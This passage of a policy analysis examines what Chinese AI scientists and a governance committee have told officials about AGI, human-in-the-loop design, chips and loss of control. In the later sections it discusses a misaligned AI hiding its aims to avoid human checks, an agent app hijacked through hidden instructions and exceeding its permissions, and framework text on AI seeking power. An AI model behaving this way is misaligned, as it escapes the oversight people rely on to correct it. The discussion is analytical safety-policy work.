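In the example this is 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 4 percentage points. The method works well only if the person is better than the machine at the cases they receive, and the machine can roughly identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. The doctor never saw the 20 cases that the machine got wrong with confidence, and these make up half of the remaining errors.

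Some of Zheng's colleagues make a bolder claim. *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence*, a book chapter by researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong and Zhejiang universities, presents such systems as stronger than a human or machine alone, and as the ultimate trustworthy way to develop AI. The example shows that a hybrid system can be stronger, but whether it is depends on the numbers.

### Four stages of AI

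At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three months after his Politburo lecture, Zheng divided the history of AI into four stages. The reporters Song Jing and Chen Cun summarised them in *WAIC2025* (宋 and 陈, 2025), an article in a Chinese electronics newspaper.

| Stage | What people supply | What the machine does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert systems | Knowledge and rules | Applies the rules |
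| Feature engineering | Features of the data, chosen by hand | Learns from those features |
| Model-driven intelligence (deep learning) | Raw data and labels | Finds the useful features itself |
| Intent-driven intelligence | Tasks and goals | Perceives and understands the world as people do, and achieves AGI |

Zheng put AI in the third stage. He used the term 通用人工智能, which can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI", for what the fourth achieves. "AGI" is the better translation here, because a machine that perceives and understands the world as people do is much more than versatile. Song and Chen's summary includes no date for the fourth stage.

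People supply less at each stage, from writing the rules at first to saying only what they want at the end. This changes what "keeping people in the loop" can mean. In the 2017 scheme, a person steps in during the process to settle the cases that the machine can't. By the intent-driven stage, the person states a goal at the start and the machine works out the rest. For example, a passenger who tells a car where to go still chooses the destination but no longer helps with the driving.

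The borders between the stages are blurry. A large language model already has some features of the fourth stage as Zheng describes it, because it learns mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, without hand-written labels, and users direct it by stating a goal. Zheng would presumably answer that it doesn't yet understand the world as a person does, which is the hardest part of his definition to test.

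### Large models and bodies

Zheng proposes to reach the fourth stage through embodied intelligence, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body and learns from what happens. He was already lecturing on "Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence" in 2023, according to ChinaTalk. *Embodied Intelligence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the idea. It appeared in the same engineering academy journal as the 2021 warning Gao signed, and was written under another of the academy's consulting projects, so it too is partly advice to the government.

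They object to training on fixed collections of data because a system that has learned to recognise objects from a database often fails on objects the database doesn't contain. An embodied system could approach an unfamiliar object, look at it from another side or pick it up, and adjust. In the design they describe, a person states a task in words or pictures, and a large model interprets it and plans. The robot observes its surroundings, uses an internal model to predict the effect of an action before taking it, and then learns from the result.

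Today's large models have only part of what this requires. The 2025 paper proposes a successor that combines sensory information, reasoning, and physical action. It describes joining generative AI to embodied intelligence as one of the effective paths to general AI. The paper's Chinese abstract calls embodied intelligence one of the key paths to AI's goal, while the English abstract calls it "a dominant way". The Chinese wording leaves room for other routes and fits the main text better.

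Many other Chinese scientists hold a view similar to Zheng's. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from leading researchers who regard embodiment as a route to AGI, and finds growing support for this approach in national and city policy. It also cautions that embodiment won't lead to AGI automatically, and that much of the research may simply produce more useful robots. A body gives a machine fresh data and a way to test its predictions, but physical experience is slower and more expensive to collect than text.

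Zheng's most recent long statement is a lecture he gave on 2 July 2026 at the China Executive Leadership Academy Pudong, a school in Shanghai where the party trains officials. ScienceNet carried an account of it by the news outlet The Paper. The lecture is a better guide to how Zheng talks to officials than his academic papers, although he gave it over a year after the Politburo lecture.

Zheng told the academy that mainstream AI was still narrow: it could beat people at particular tasks but struggled to teach itself across fields. Deep learning finds a function, a rule that turns an input into an output. A language model, for example, predicts the next word from the text so far. Zheng said that this doesn't amount to understanding the world as people do, and that a machine's emotional answer isn't proof that it has any inner experience.

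The word "narrow" is hard to defend if it literally means limited to one task, because by mid-2026 a single model could translate, write software and do advanced mathematics. Zheng's claim about learning across fields is easier to defend, since it concerns how a machine acquires a new skill without its makers' help.

He also warned about hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false text. He said one such error can distort everything that follows in a long conversation or a complicated plan, and can cause a machine that acts to behave wrongly. He blamed models' reliance on statistical correlation and their weak causal reasoning, but acknowledged that some models had begun to check their own work.

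### How sceptical he is

A reader who knows only the Pudong lecture might, with some reason, take Zheng for an old-school sceptic who thinks that neural networks merely match patterns and that human-level AI is a fantasy or centuries away. He denies that current models understand the world, traces the thinking behind narrow AI back to Aristotle's logic, and wrote in 2017 that no degree of intelligence would let machines replace people completely.

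His other statements don't fit easily with the view that language models only imitate text. He presents AGI as the next stage of the field, and the 2025 paper opens by describing AI's goal as machines that think and act like people. Even in the Pudong lecture, he said that to predict words well, a model has to learn grammar, meaning, knowledge and patterns of reasoning, and gradually approaches the real structure behind language. The 2025 paper goes further, describing large models as having leapt from fitting data to logical reasoning and crediting the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning that emerged from training.

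According to ChinaTalk, Zheng has also asked scientists neither to believe the hype about AI nor to keep raising the standard it must meet each time it advances. From 2016 to 2021 he repeatedly named three challenges for the field: getting machines to learn without teachers, to perceive and understand the world as people do, and to have self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. The third is a surprising goal for a supposed sceptic. ChinaTalk suggests that language models have arguably met the first, since they learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text.

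So Zheng doubts that today's models are enough to reach AGI, but he doesn't doubt that engineers can reach it. His 2017 claim that machines can't replace people is consistent with this if people still decide what machines should do, as they do in his description of the fourth stage. Or he may have become more optimistic after language models improved. It's unclear from his published remarks which explanation is right.

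ChinaTalk errs in the other direction. It describes both of the Politburo's lecturers on AI as vocal about its risks, and compares Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning who warn that AI could escape human control. The 2021 paper gives the comparison some support in Gao's case. As evidence about Zheng, the profile says that he has called AI a double-edged sword, pointed out that technology has caused disasters before, and asked philosophers and lawyers to help with the risks. Many people with no particular fear of AGI would agree with all of this.

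The 2025 paper is more revealing because it had plenty of room for the subject. Its section on the risks facing China is about weak basic research, underdeveloped open-source platforms, short-term planning and how universities assess their staff. It describes embodied AI as a global race and calls for China to lead it. It says that large models are "black boxes" with opaque decisions and hard-to-predict behaviour, and that this limits how controllable a robot can be. It also calls for "value alignment", meaning making sure that models' output follows ethical rules. The paper doesn't discuss machines that deceive their makers or resist correction.

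The paper is also not entirely consistent about control. It predicts that joining large models to embodied AI will make a robot's behaviour easier to explain and control, but soon afterwards it lists the opacity of large models as a main obstacle to controllable robots. Both could be true if researchers first give the models better causal reasoning, as the paper recommends, but how to do that is still an open problem.

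### When the machine is better than its checker

Zheng wants to keep people in the loop mainly for engineering reasons. People can handle some situations that machines can't, so a system that includes both makes fewer mistakes. That also makes it safer, since a mistake by a car or a medical system can kill someone. But the risk he addresses is that machines aren't capable enough, while the danger in the 2021 paper is that they are too capable for people to correct.

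The difference becomes important as machines improve. Suppose a new version of the invented scan-reading machine makes only 4 mistakes on the 800 easier scans and 10 on the 200 harder ones. On its own, it gets 14 of the 1,000 scans wrong, or 1.4%. If the hospital keeps sending the 200 harder scans to the same doctor, who still gets 20 of them wrong, the doctor adds 10 errors and the total rises to 24, or 2.4%. Anyone who wanted people in the loop only for accuracy should then take the doctor out.

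The doctor could stay useful for longer by overruling the machine only for a clear reason, such as knowing something about the patient that isn't in the scan. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A person can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them would have taken too long. When work can be checked this way, a weaker checker can still catch a stronger machine's mistakes. A long-term economic plan is harder to check because its faults may show only years later.

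Time is another limit, as researchers in Zheng's own field know well. A person who is responsible for a decision but can't make it in time provides little safety. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres every second, so it goes about 140 metres if a distracted driver needs five seconds to understand what is happening and take over.

A separate argument for human involvement is that people may want to keep the power to stop a machine even when it usually judges better than they do, because it may be pursuing the wrong goal. They would accept some extra errors to keep that power, much as a country may prefer elected ministers to cleverer officials whom nobody can remove. This would be a safety doctrine in the full sense, and it would still hold after machines became more accurate than the people checking them.

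Referring uncertain cases to a person does little to secure that power, however. A machine with a wrong goal can be certain about how to achieve it, and so have no reason to ask for help. If it also hides its aims, as in the scenario Gao and his co-authors borrowed from Bostrom, it will avoid referring the cases that would expose it. People would need a way to inspect and stop the machine without relying on it to involve them. The 2017 scheme partly provides this by allowing a person to step in when the system behaves abnormally, but someone has to recognise the behaviour as abnormal.

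Zheng's fourth stage makes that recognition harder. A person who settles difficult cases all day sees much of how the machine behaves, but one who only states a goal may not find out that the machine misinterpreted it until the work is done.

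## Tan Tieniu, Sun Ninghui and Yu Xiaohui: AI as infrastructure and industry

Tan Tieniu and Sun Ninghui have lectured the NPC Standing Committee on AI, and Yu Xiaohui has lectured the Politburo on future industries. All three treat AI mainly as a general-purpose technology that changes an economy as it spreads from industry to industry, as steam power and electricity did. On this view, China most needs chips, data centres and software that ordinary firms can afford, and it matters much less when machines will match people. Tan treats AGI as a matter for later, Sun calls it controversial and makes no forecast, and Yu doesn't discuss it in his account of where AI is heading.

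Tan spoke in 2018 and Sun in 2024. The texts of their lectures are the best direct evidence of what scientists tell senior Chinese officials about AI.

### Tan in 2018: general AI as a distant goal

Like Zheng Nanning, Tan works on computer vision and pattern recognition. He was deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences when he gave his lecture. He told the legislators that recent progress was mostly in specialised AI, which does a single task with clear requirements and limits. Such systems, he said, could already beat people in tests of one ability. His examples included the Go program AlphaGo, face recognition, and speech recognition with an error rate of 5.1%, about as good as a professional stenographer. A general AI would do everything a brain does, from seeing and judging to planning and design, and would apply what it learned from one case to others. Tan thought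 research on it was only beginning. He also called it "strong AI" and "multi-domain intelligence", so he meant breadth of ability, not consciousness.

To show how far AI had to go, Tan borrowed three phases of its development from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. People write the rules in the first phase, machines learn statistical patterns from data in the second, and machines become autonomous in the third. He put the field in the second phase, when machines perceive and learn well but are very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

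He also said that machines had intelligence but not wisdom, and could compute but not "calculate", in the English version. The Chinese word was probably *suanji*, which means to scheme. If so, Tan was making a pun rather than reporting a finding, but his listeners would have thought he meant that machines can't plot. The paper that Gao Wen signed three years later warned that a future machine might plot.

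Tan divided commentators into an "angel camp", which expects a fourth industrial revolution, and a "devil camp", which thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and could start a third world war. He thought it was wrong to believe that AI was about to overtake people completely or that robots would enslave humanity within 30 years, and equally wrong to expect general intelligence very soon. He said scientists had a duty to help the government, companies and the public see AI objectively, and he wanted to end the public's panic.

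Tan presented the fear of losing control of AI in a form that is easy to dismiss. He didn't address the more careful argument that a machine with the wrong goal might resist correction, although Bostrom had published it four years earlier. He mentioned the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that many AI researchers had signed, as evidence that foreigners took regulation seriously. Several of them concern superintelligence and AI that improves itself, which Tan didn't bring up. The problems he discussed were legal and social, such as privacy, bias, who owns what AI creates, and whether a robot could be a legal person.

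Much of Tan's caution came from the history of AI. After early successes in the 1950s, researchers set goals they couldn't meet. For example, their programs failed to prove that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous, a standard exercise for first-year mathematics students. Expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, revived the field in the 1970s but later disappointed people too. Tan blamed several of these slumps on unrealistic goals. He called all-round human-level intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" of AI but wanted researchers to approach it in stages.

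Tan described the move from specialised to general AI as an inevitable trend, and noted that the US government, DeepMind and Microsoft were all pursuing general AI. But he said that general intelligence in any real environment would need theory and technology to build up over the medium and long term, and he didn't say how many years that would take.

His advice was mostly about catching up. China had 1,040 AI companies and the United States had 2,039, according to figures he took from Yu's institute and the consultancy Gartner. Tan's own team counted 248 high-quality papers from China and 1,325 from the United States on subjects including general intelligence and deep learning. The US government had also recently barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American parts. Tan concluded that China needed its own chips and basic software. He also warned local governments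 and investors against rushing into AI after AlphaGo's victories and then leaving when the results disappointed them.

The line between specialised and general AI was fairly clear in 2018 because nearly every program did only one task. Large language models blurred it within a few years, since a single model could write, translate and program. Sun had to explain these models in the committee's next lecture on AI.

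### Sun's history of AI, told through its computers

Sun designs computers. He was born in 1968, and has directed a national research centre for intelligent computers and headed the computer science school at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024). The blog post *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"* (2024) reprints his full lecture in Chinese, with a rough translation.

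Sun began with the abacus and divided the history of computing into mechanical, electronic, networked and intelligent eras. He counted five successful kinds of computing platform: supercomputers, company servers, personal computers, smartphones, and the small computers inside industrial and military equipment. People had long wanted a sixth, built around AI, but it didn't exist yet. He dated the intelligent era from 2020 and said that in this era AI would end up wherever there was a computer.

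He told the history of AI in the same way, saying that every advance since 1956 had rested on a new generation of computing devices. As a warning, he cited expert systems, for which Japan built special computers while China ran its programs on general-purpose machines. Expert systems faded, but the Chinese project gave rise to lasting companies, including the computer maker Sugon and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. The example supports spending on computers that many kinds of AI can use, because they keep their value when a particular approach fails.

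Sun explained clearly how engineers make a chatbot. After training a model to predict the next word, they show it examples of instructions and good replies, then use rewards to align it with human values. GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had about 170 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips. He also said that its 300 billion words of training text equalled all the English on the internet, but the internet has far more. A legislator who believed him might have thought that models were about to run out of text, but developers went on to train them on many times as much.

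His account of scaling, the way models improve as they grow, mixes two ideas. One is that abilities jump once a model passes a certain size, for reasons that scientists dispute. The other is that performance rises steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, its data and its computing power. For computing power *C*, the second idea amounts to:

performance = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*

Each tenfold increase in computing power then adds the same amount, *b*. That explains the explosive demand for chips, since each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last. It also has a useful implication for a country under chip controls, although Sun didn't draw it out. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power trails by *b*, however large both become, and it can close the gap by finding a method ten times as efficient, provided the rival doesn't copy it. If abilities jump at certain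 sizes instead, the laboratory with less computing power may lack some of them altogether until it can train a bigger model.

### What Sun told the legislators about AGI

Sun discussed AGI after describing four research frontiers: models that handle sight and sound as well as text, models that generate video, robots, and AI for scientific research. He put the English words "Artificial General Intelligence" beside 通用人工智能, so the Chinese term certainly doesn't mean "versatile AI" here. An endnote defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence and can learn quickly and think creatively across fields.

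Sun called general intelligence an extremely challenging and controversial topic. He described a bet between a philosopher and a neuroscientist on whether researchers would discover within 25 years how the brain produces consciousness. The philosopher won in 2023, after experiments in six laboratories fully supported neither of two leading theories. Sun compared the study of intelligence with physics, where researchers understood the large-scale world thoroughly before they turned to atoms. With large models, he said, researchers are still studying intelligence on the large scale, through data, and don't yet understand it well even there. He concluded that looking for answers directly in the nervous system would be difficult.

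This is a reason to doubt that brain science offers a short cut, so it counts against the neurocomputers in the paper Gao signed. But the bet has little bearing on whether or when AGI will arrive, because the endnote defines AGI by a machine's abilities and doesn't require it to be conscious. Sun called AGI hard but gave no date for it.

Sun was bolder a few minutes earlier, when discussing science. He said that if models could progress from statistical inference to real reasoning, they might acquire an imagination like Einstein's and break through the limits of human understanding. He called this the truly disruptive prospect. A machine that did this would meet much of the endnote's definition of AGI, but Sun presented it as a gain in research efficiency and did not ask who would control it.

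### Fakes, foreign values and chips

The risks Sun did name were already familiar in 2024. He described a digital copy of a South Korean presidential candidate that spoke lines his campaign staff had written, a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering, and a company that lost $35 million to fraud involving a cloned voice. He said that models produce confident-sounding falsehoods and that users can easily get harmful answers from them. He also criticized models for producing narratives from the standpoint of Western values, and warned that ChatGPT could collect "Chinese knowledge" from its users that China might not have.

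Geopolitechs describes these as mainly content security risks, which is fair, since nearly all of them concern what a model says or what people do with it. Sun wanted China to pass an AI law quickly, with rules on disclosure and audits and a way to trace who is responsible when something goes wrong. He did not mention machines that deceive their makers or improve themselves.

He spent longer on competition with the United States. He said China was following the United States and would trail it for a long time in talent, algorithms, data and computing power. American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and the processes Chinese factories could use for mass production were two to three generations behind. Nvidia also had CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. Nearly 20,000 people worked on it, 20 times the combined staff of China's AI chip companies.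 Each of those companies also protected its own business, so their chips, software and applications didn't work well together.

Sun set out three roads for building a complete system, from chips to applications.

| Road | What China would do | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Stay compatible with the American system, including CUDA | Realistic, and most Chinese internet companies already do it | The gap is hard to narrow and may widen |
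| B | Build closed systems for fields such as the military, weather forecasting and the courts, with chips from older Chinese processes | China controls the whole system | Can't unite most Chinese companies or spread abroad |
| C | Build an open-source system with foreign partners, based on RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor obeys | Companies can make their own chips cheaply and share data and models | None given |

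Sun presented these as alternatives, though the commentary in the blog post treats them as three steps to be followed in order. The Diplomat's view that he favoured the third is a sensible reading, since he listed no drawback for it and wanted Chinese companies to become its main contributors. But the third option does have a drawback, because a free design standard gives a company the right to design a processor but not a factory able to make an advanced one, and Sun had just described how far behind the factories were.

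On the second choice, he preferred building infrastructure to competing over models, because 80% of China's small and medium-sized firms needed AI that was cheap and easy to use. He wanted the state to help make data, computing power and general models available to everyone, like water and electricity. His plan, like Gao's, included a national computing network.

The third choice was about where to use AI. Sun thought Americans had neglected factories in favor of finance and software. He listed deep learning and large models among the things Silicon Valley had hyped, along with the metaverse and blockchain. He said China should start with a few industries, such as machinery, where it was strong, and medicine, where it could catch up quickly. His test of success was whether AI could cut the cost of a product so far that the number of users and the size of the industry grew tenfold, as steam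 engines had done for textiles.

Sun was not a neutral judge of how much computers matter. Loongson, Cambricon and Sugon, three of the companies he named as victims of American sanctions, grew out of his own institute. These ties may help explain why he saw so much of AI's future as a problem of supplying chips, though they don't make him wrong about the chips.

His description of China as a follower has become outdated faster than the rest of the lecture. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an opinion article from August, cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, as evidence that China is no longer merely catching up. Openness has therefore worked fairly well for models, though it can't solve the shortage of advanced chips.

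The Diplomat calls the lecture a rare glimpse of the top leadership's thinking, but it shows only what one computer architect told the legislature.

### Yu Xiaohui: models that evolve and agents that work

Yu is president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It publishes statistics and reports on the telecoms and AI industries and tracks how quickly companies release new models. In a speech after Yu's lecture in January 2026, Xi listed the main future industries, which included quantum technology, fusion and embodied AI, but not AGI. The party journal *Qiushi* later printed the speech as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026).

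Yu set out his own views on AI in a May 2026 *Qiushi* article whose title means "accurately grasping the frontiers and competitive landscape of AI". He writes that AI has reached human or even superhuman levels in some fields and is moving from "passive training" towards "self-evolution".

"Self-evolution" sounds like the recursive self-improvement that Gao and his co-authors warned about in 2021. Yu's evidence is that, according to his institute, the time between versions of the best models has fallen from months to weeks since 2024. Human teams could achieve that with better methods and more chips, so the figure doesn't show that models improve themselves. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), its yearly report on the AI industry, comes closer to describing self-improvement, with models that keep improving through reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in real environments. Both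 texts treat such improvement as progress. Yu's main conclusion from the fast pace is commercial: leading Chinese teams can often catch up on a key technology within one or two versions, and sometimes get ahead.

He is most enthusiastic about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He writes that a few people could supervise hundreds or thousands of them and do the work of a team of dozens or even more than a hundred. He expects AI to become a "symbiotic partner" in production and daily life. The CAICT report uses the same phrase and contrasts it with a "smart tool".

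Yu also explains why cheaper AI can increase the demand for computing power. The cost of generating a given amount of text with a mainstream model has fallen by 99% in three years, yet people have found so many new uses that revenue has risen. At the new price, that requires use to grow more than a hundredfold. He thinks larger models still perform better, but that each extra unit of investment now brings less improvement, so efficiency matters more. His example is DeepSeek, which matched top models at low cost.

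Yu is more up to date on safety than Sun. He discusses an agent app known in China as "Crayfish", which became popular around the world early in 2026. Its permissions were unclear, and it could leak private information. An attacker could also hijack it by hiding instructions in text it read or by tampering with software it depended on. These faults affect what a machine does as well as what it says, and an agent that exceeds its permissions is a small example of people losing control of AI. Yu treats these faults as engineering and governance problems, alongside worries about jobs.

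Yu doesn't discuss AGI when he describes these trends, which reveals little about his private opinion. Someone who expects AGI soon could still leave it out of an article about industrial competition in a party journal, and "superhuman in some fields" is compatible with almost any forecast.

### The case for spreading AI, and its blind spot

The best argument for this view is that an invention makes a country richer only when people use it. Suppose one country has the best model, which raises output by 10% wherever it is used, but only a fifth of the economy uses it, so total output rises by 2%. A second country has a weaker model that adds 7%, but half of its economy uses it, so total output rises by 3.5%. China's leaders might reasonably prefer to be the second country, particularly if American controls keep the best chips out of reach. Using a model also produces data and experience that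 improve the next one, as Yu argues about factories.

Pan Jiaofeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thinks China is already in that position. In China Daily's *NPC deputy Pan Jiaofeng* (2026), he said that Chinese use of large models was nearly double American use. Usage doesn't measure how much people gain from the models, but it suggests that cost is no longer keeping them away.

The plan also makes sense whether AGI comes in five years, in fifty or never, because cheap computing power, good data and trained engineers would be worth having in any case. A government that bet everything on AGI arriving soon could repeat the disappointments Tan recounts.

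But the plan may fail if AI becomes more than a tool that people use. The calculation above assumes that the first country's lead stays roughly the same size. If AI does much of the research that produces better AI, the leader may develop each version faster than the last, and a follower who used to catch up within two versions may fall further behind. Sun expected AI to transform science, but he left this possibility out of his strategy.

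The safeguards also assume that AI is a tool. Sun's audits and rules on responsibility are meant to identify who is to blame after something goes wrong, which is of limited help if a system acts against everyone's wishes and nobody can stop it. Making AI into infrastructure would also make it harder to switch off, since hospitals, factories and power grids would depend on it. By contrast, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation argued in an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should be the top priority as companies race towards superintelligence.

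The problem could soon become practical in the future workplace Yu describes. If five people supervise 1,000 agents, each person is responsible for 200 and can spend less than two and a half minutes on each in an eight-hour day. That may be enough if the agents only sort invoices and ask for help when they are unsure. Strict permissions and good records of what each agent did would also help, and engineers can build both without settling when AGI will arrive. But the supervisors would still rely on the agents, or on other software, to show them where to look.

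## The national expert committee on AI governance and long-term risk

In June 2019, a committee of seven experts under China's science ministry published a short official text calling for research into the risks of AI more advanced than any that existed then. Gao Wen and his co-authors warned about runaway general AI two years later. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, has since said that the most worrying risk from AI is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

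### The committee and its chair

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee in March 2019, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Its job was to research policy recommendations on AI governance and find areas for international cooperation. According to the Chinese announcement of the committee's first text, the office that carries out the state's 2017 AI plan founded the committee. The ministry led that plan, so the two accounts are compatible.

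The plan, which came before the committee, also helps to explain what the committee wrote. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the State Council wanted an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025.

Xue and the political scientist Gao Qiqi came from the social sciences. Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences study AI modelled on the brain. Zhou Bowen, a specialist in language processing, was then at the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi ran the face-recognition company Megvii. The seventh member was Li Renhan of Shanghai University. At least two members have other ties to the small circle of scientists around the leadership. Huang later co-wrote the 2021 paper that Gao Wen signed, and Zhou briefed the premier in February 2026.

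The committee advises and can't make law. It made itself responsible for explaining its 2021 norms and guiding their implementation, but it has no stated power to inspect or fine companies.

Xue can also reach officials outside the committee he chairs, so any influence he has had on government may not have come through it. His biography at Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua college he heads, lists him as a counsellor to the State Council, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls him an important external adviser to it. He also sat with Gao Wen on the Strategic Advisory Committee for the 2017 plan, which first met in November 2017, according to CSET.

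It is unclear whether the committee is still active. The college biography and a July 2026 profile in the newsletter Pekingnology both call Xue its chair, but there is no obvious public record of it meeting or issuing a new text in 2026. This may mean little, because Chinese media reported only two events that the whole Strategic Advisory Committee attended. Still, the industry ministry and nine other agencies signed the detailed rules on AI ethics that China issued in April 2026. The committee has probably become less important as ministries have taken over writing rules, although its members may still advise them privately.

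### The 2019 clause on more advanced AI

The Governance Principles of June 2019 are about two pages long. The eight principles cover harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and control, responsibility, cooperation and "agile governance". Drafting them was the committee's main task that year. It collected suggestions online and consulted outsiders, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee.

The sentence about the future comes at the end, under agile governance. The committee wanted China to "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" (New America's translation) and to keep AI developing in a way that benefits society.

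The Chinese text is a little stronger than the translation. In the Chinese, "future" more naturally describes the AI than the risks, so the phrase means the potential risks of more advanced AI to come. The Chinese also has 人类 ("humanity") where the translation has "society". Harm to society might mean job losses or fake news, but a reference to AI that stays beneficial to humanity leaves room for much larger dangers.

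The committee wrote 更高级人工智能, "higher-level AI", and avoided both of the usual Chinese terms for AGI. Its wording could cover anything from a better face-recognition system to a superintelligence. Huang probably took it to mean superhuman machines, which have long interested him. There is no public record of who proposed the clause or what the other members thought it meant.

The principle on safety and control is about present-day engineering. AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually reach the point where people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. "Gradually" is realistic, but it also means a company can release a system before it has any of these qualities.

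### Human control in the 2021 norms

The Ethical Norms of September 2021 are longer, with six basic requirements for everyone and 18 more for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. In the requirement on controllability, the committee wrote that people should be free to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it and to halt the system at any time. It also wrote, in CSET's translation, "Ensure that AI is always under human control" (*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021).

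Another English version, in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. The Chinese original has no word for "meaningful", so a reader of that translation could easily think the committee had set out a more developed idea of control than it did.

The freedoms to refuse, leave and halt are mostly a customer's freedoms. Anyone who closes a chatbot has used them, even if the company that trained it can't predict what the model will do next. The sentence about human control is much broader. It applies to all AI at all times, so it would cover a machine that resisted being switched off. But the committee stated only the goal. A right to halt a machine is useful only if the machine can't prevent it, and the norms include no method for ensuring that.

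They include some practical steps. Managers of AI should monitor and evaluate risks and set up early-warning systems. Suppliers should prepare for emergencies and be ready to help others intervene in a system. Everyone should avoid both underestimating and exaggerating ethical risks. In two years, the committee's language became firmer on control but vaguer about the future. The explicit reference to more advanced AI is gone, and the nearest equivalent is a line about the "potential risks" of AI's development.

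Explaining the norms in an interview with his college, Xue said that if people ignore a new technology's small problems, these can grow until the whole of society opposes it and it can't develop further. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that move AI forward together. On this account, the norms were partly meant to protect the industry from a public backlash, a concern that has little to do with machines escaping control.

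### Where the wording went next

Much of the committee's vocabulary appears in later documents from more senior bodies. The table includes the first Politburo session on AI, which took place before the committee was formed.

| Date | Text | Wording on control and future risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2018 | Politburo readout | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable |
| June 2019 | Committee's Governance Principles | The same three qualities; AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust; research on the risks of more advanced AI |
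| September 2021 | Committee's Ethical Norms | AI always under human control; risk monitoring, early warning and emergency plans |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced | AI always under human control; AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national cybersecurity standards body | Future AI might seek power and try to take control from people |
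| April 2025 | Politburo readout | Technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Revised AI Safety Governance Framework | Preventing loss of control becomes one of the principles |
| July 2026 | Xi's keynote in Shanghai | AI should be safe and controllable; mentions loss of control |

Repeated wording is evidence of influence only if the later drafters would have been unlikely to write it without the earlier text. The Politburo used "safe, reliable and controllable" five months before the committee existed, so the experts were repeating the leaders, and the phrase's appearance in later documents is not evidence of the committee's influence.

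The 2023 Initiative is a better case because it uses the same Chinese sentence about human control as the 2021 norms and lists the four qualities from the 2019 principles in the same order. Four words have 24 possible orders, so a chance match is unlikely even if two drafters happened to pick the same four. Someone who worked on the Initiative had probably read the committee's texts or helped to write them. In the norms, the sentence on control follows a list of what users may do, but the Initiative makes it a duty of AI developers, who can do far more to keep a system under control.

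That is reasonable evidence that wording in a text with Xi's name on it came from the committee. It doesn't show that Xi or anyone near him came to fear powerful AI as a result. Officials who draft a document on AI governance look for approved language, and a science ministry committee is an obvious source.

The committee's bland phrases have reappeared in official language, just as its alarming ones have. In 2019 the committee called for an international governance framework with "broad consensus". Xi called for a global framework with broad consensus in his 2026 speech, and a Xinhua commentary on the speech was even closer to the committee's wording. This similarity does not prove that a professor persuaded the leadership to seek consensus.

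The April 2025 readout is even weaker evidence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that the readout's phrase about monitoring, warning and emergency response was new, but that the 2021 norms contained similar mechanisms. The national emergency plan, which the government had revised two months before the session, also contained them. The Politburo could have taken the idea from either document, or from how China already handles floods and epidemics.

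The 2024 version of the Safety Governance Framework describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, none of which the committee's principles or norms mention. The committee's clause on more advanced AI may have made such a passage easier to write, but the drafters could have taken the scenario directly from the large foreign and Chinese literature that existed on the subject by 2024.

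Officials who use the same word may not mean the same thing by it. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS pointed out that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She found Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, newer and more interesting, but doubted that it showed concern about misaligned machines in the sense AI safety researchers use. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS, a security studies institute at Tsinghua, says that Chinese writers have no settled definition of loss of control. They generally treat it as the opposite of control, which doesn't clarify the term unless control is also defined.

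### Xue Lan on AGI and loss of control

Xue's own statements are clearer than his committee's. He and Gao Qiqi, two of the committee's seven members, co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in 2024. The paper warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It has about 25 authors, so it is weak evidence of how either man would put the argument himself, but both were willing to put their names to it.

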